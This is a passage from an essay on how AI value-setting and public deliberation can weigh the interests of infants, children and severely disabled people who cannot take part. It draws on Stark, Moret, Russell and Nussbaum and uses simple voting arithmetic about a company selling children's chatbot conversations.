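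In *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, Stark proposes keeping Rawls's assumption of full cooperation when the parties choose basic principles, but dropping it when they write a constitution and decide on a social minimum. Parties who know they might be unable to cooperate would want a high and comprehensive minimum. *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* credits her with taking Rawls's reasons for the assumption seriously, but regards her inclusion of non-cooperators as incomplete. One reason for doubt is that the parties would still have chosen the basic principles knowing that they could cooperate.

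A designer could adapt Stark's idea by asking participants to choose a disclosure rule without knowing whether they will be the resident, the care worker or the manager. This would discourage them from favouring their own position. But they would still have to judge what it is like to be the resident, and not knowing their own role wouldn't help them do that.

### When others' concern is the only protection

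Adrià Moret raises a related objection to coherent extrapolated volition in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. The standard version starts from the wishes of living humans, and Moret argues that animals and possible future digital minds would then count only as far as those humans, after reflection, cared about them.

Moret compares this with two invented proposals, one that extrapolates only the wishes of an AI company's chief executive and one that extrapolates only men's. With enough reflection, the executive or the men might come to care about everyone else as much as themselves. Moret argues that this possibility does not justify leaving the others out, since they would suffer if it didn't happen. He wants the AI to extrapolate the wishes of every being that can feel.

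Moret thinks the danger is greater for animals than for people. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they cause farmed animals immense suffering for taste. He also fears suffering on an astronomical scale, partly because digital minds might be easy to copy. He does not claim that his alternative is best all things considered, because an attempt to build it could go wrong or provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

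Moret's basic argument applies to infants in any deliberation limited to adults, since infants' interests will have as much influence as the adults choose to give them. His evidence of neglect is much weaker for infants. Most adults feel strongly about babies, many have raised one, and Moret expects people to care more about excluded humans than about animals. His argument about copied minds does not apply to infants. The standard version of coherent extrapolated volition also includes them. Moret reports Yudkowsky's view that it would be "jerkish" to leave out powerless humans, a group that Moret says might include children and people with severe disabilities.

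The man is in a more dangerous position than the infant because people are less likely to have known someone like him, and his life is less like theirs. Nussbaum observes that in an earlier period Sesha would probably have died in infancy or lived in an institution with minimal care. People evidently can neglect human beings they find unfamiliar.

Moret's remedy would only partly help the infant. He argues that any being that can feel at least wants good experiences and freedom from bad ones, and an AI could count that wish without inventing an upbringing for the infant. The infant's wish for comfort is a reason for somebody to come when the infant cries, but not a reason to prefer one rule over another about who may read the record of the crying.

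Moret also reports the AI researcher Stuart Russell's reply that people's preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI that planned further ahead than people do might act on that concern more consistently. This reply is more convincing for children, because adults usually love them more than they love animals. Russell also doubted that people could justify building an AI that cared more about animals than they do. That doubt is weaker for children, because states that ratify the CRC accept that a child's best interests are a primary consideration, however much particular adults care.

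### How much concern is enough

People can sincerely care about others but not enough to change how they vote. Suppose a company wants to sell advertisers what children tell its chatbot and use the money to make the service cheaper for adults. The policy benefits each of 100 adults by 1 unit and harms each of 40 children by 4 units, so it does more harm than good overall (100 − 160 = −60).

Only the adults vote. Each weighs their own gain against the average child's loss, counting that loss at a fraction *w* of an equal loss to themselves:

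Value to the adult = 1 − 4*w*

An adult who gives the child's loss a weight *w* of one-fifth gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and votes for the policy. If all 100 adults use this weight, it passes unanimously. An adult votes against it only when *w* exceeds one-quarter. In general, this threshold is the adult's gain divided by the child's loss, so the more adults stand to gain, the more weight they must give the child's loss before they will vote to protect the child.

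The result also depends on how the adults picture the children. Suppose each adult adds up the effects on everyone instead of thinking about an average child, and gives all other people, adults and children alike, the weight *w*. The other 99 adults gain 99 units and the children lose 160:

Value to the adult = 1 + 99*w* − 160*w* = 1 − 61*w*

The adult now opposes the policy if *w* is more than 1/61, or about 1.6%. The adults who counted others at one-fifth would all vote against it, although they care no more about others than before. In a simulation, asking agents to consider "a typical child" could therefore produce the opposite result from asking them to add up the effects on everybody.

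Russell's reply runs into a further difficulty when some adults care more about children than others do. Suppose that 40 of the adults are parents who count the average child's loss as fully as their own, and the other 60 count it at one-fifth. Each parent values the policy at −3, and each of the other adults values it at 0.2. The policy passes by 60 votes to 40. If the system added up the strength of people's preferences instead of counting votes, the total would be −120 + 12 = −108, and the policy would fail.

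Measuring the strength of preferences makes better use of parents' concern, at least when parents want what is good for their children. But if the rule is about what a chatbot tells parents, some of the strength of their preference would come from their own wish to know.

Adding up everyone's interests can also fail to protect children, even if every child counts equally. With 200 adults instead of 100, the total effect of selling the children's conversations would be 200 − 160 = +40, so the policy would count as an improvement even though the children would lose just as much as before. Nussbaum criticizes utilitarianism for allowing this, since it cannot rule out in advance results that are extremely harsh on a particular group.

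Her remedy is a minimum that nobody may trade away. In a deliberation, participants could agree that no policy may allow anyone to sell what a child says in confidence, however much adults would gain. Adults would still decide what the minimum contained, but they would have less reason to set it low if they decided before any company made an offer. Stark's parties similarly choose a social minimum before they know their own abilities.

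### Imagining lives that participants have not lived

The calculations assume that the adults know how much the children lose. If they recognize only a share *m* of the loss, the value of the policy to each adult becomes 1 − 4*wm*. An adult who counts a child's loss at half their own but notices only 40% of it values the policy at 1 − (4 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2. An adult who sees the whole loss but counts it at one-fifth arrives at the same value, so both vote for the policy. Better information could change only the first adult's vote, because the second already knows the full loss.

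The political theorist Robert Goodin has proposed that deliberators imagine absent people and consider how a decision looks from their position. This can extend a discussion to people whom no organizer could invite, including infants. It can also help participants notice what they have overlooked. For example, participants who favour a monitor that reports only to parents may change their minds when asked to imagine a night when the child needs help and nobody comes.

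Imagination is less reliable when participants know little about the life they are imagining. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described a "disability paradox", in which many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect it to be poor. Dresser makes a similar point about dementia, which healthy people often expect to be more miserable than it is.

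This kind of mistake can harm the man even if the participants feel sorry for him. If they believe he enjoys little, they may conclude that he has little to lose from constant monitoring. They may also assume his distress is part of his condition and never ask whether somebody is causing it.

Outsiders often blame an impairment for difficulties that come from a person's surroundings. Nussbaum gives the example of wheelchair users, who can do their jobs in buildings with ramps. Wheelchair racers also finish marathons faster than runners. Buildings and streets already suit the limits of the majority, so most people do not notice how much help they receive. Participants choosing rules for a care home could likewise overlook how noise, staffing and routines make a resident's life harder.

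The usual objection to relying on disabled people's own reports is that people adapt, and may say life is good because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Nussbaum raises this problem for any theory that measures well-being by satisfied preferences, since subordination can shape what people want, and animals raised in bad conditions cannot imagine a life they have never known. A resident who has spent 30 years in an institution may likewise say she does not mind staff reading her letters because she has never had any privacy.

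This is a good reason to question some reports, but it does not make outsiders' predictions more accurate. The term "adaptation" covers very different changes. A person who loses their sight and comes to love music has gained a real source of enjoyment, while the resident who stopped asking for privacy because staff always refused has gained nothing. Offering the alternative for a while and then asking again is one way to tell which has happened. Staff could leave the resident's letters sealed for three months, then ask whether she wants them to start opening her letters again.

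The objection also applies differently to the man, who makes no reports about his quality of life. Participants would have to rely on people who have watched him closely, and those observers might misread him too.

Persona agents face the same difficulty as human outsiders, because much of what they have learned about some groups comes from people outside those groups. A designer who wants agents to weigh disabled people's interests should therefore give the agents evidence, including first-hand accounts and carers' dated observations. For the nine-year-old, the evidence has to include what children say, since nobody can judge a child's best interests properly without hearing the child. So the third arrangement needs real children to contribute, even though none of them has a seat.

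### Rules that adults have already written

AI developers already weigh children's interests on their behalf. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both prohibit the models from producing sexual material involving minors. Adults wrote this rule to protect children, and they didn't need evidence of what children think of it.

It is also an unusually easy case. Adults give up nothing to which they have a legitimate claim, so the gain in the earlier formula is close to zero. Children could suffer enormous harm, so even slight concern for them is enough to support the ban. A principle from Anthropic's public-input exercise, which favours answers accessible to people with disabilities, similarly places little burden on anyone else.

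People who care about children can still overlook their interests when nothing in the task brings children to mind, as participants in OpenAI's public-input work did when they judged erotica. Some of them might have answered differently if the question had mentioned that a child could be using the system.

Disclosure rules are harder because the adults involved have more to gain. Parents may want to know what their children say, care homes may want records that protect them from complaints, and developers may want a rule that is cheap to implement and limits their liability. Each group can sincerely describe its preferred rule as protecting a vulnerable person.

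A developer could make this easier to detect by publishing a short account with each rule. For the AI aid, the developer would state which of the resident's interests the rule protects, what evidence supports that judgment and who else benefits. If the only evidence for reporting his distress to every member of staff came from the company that runs the home, a disabled people's organization would know what to question.
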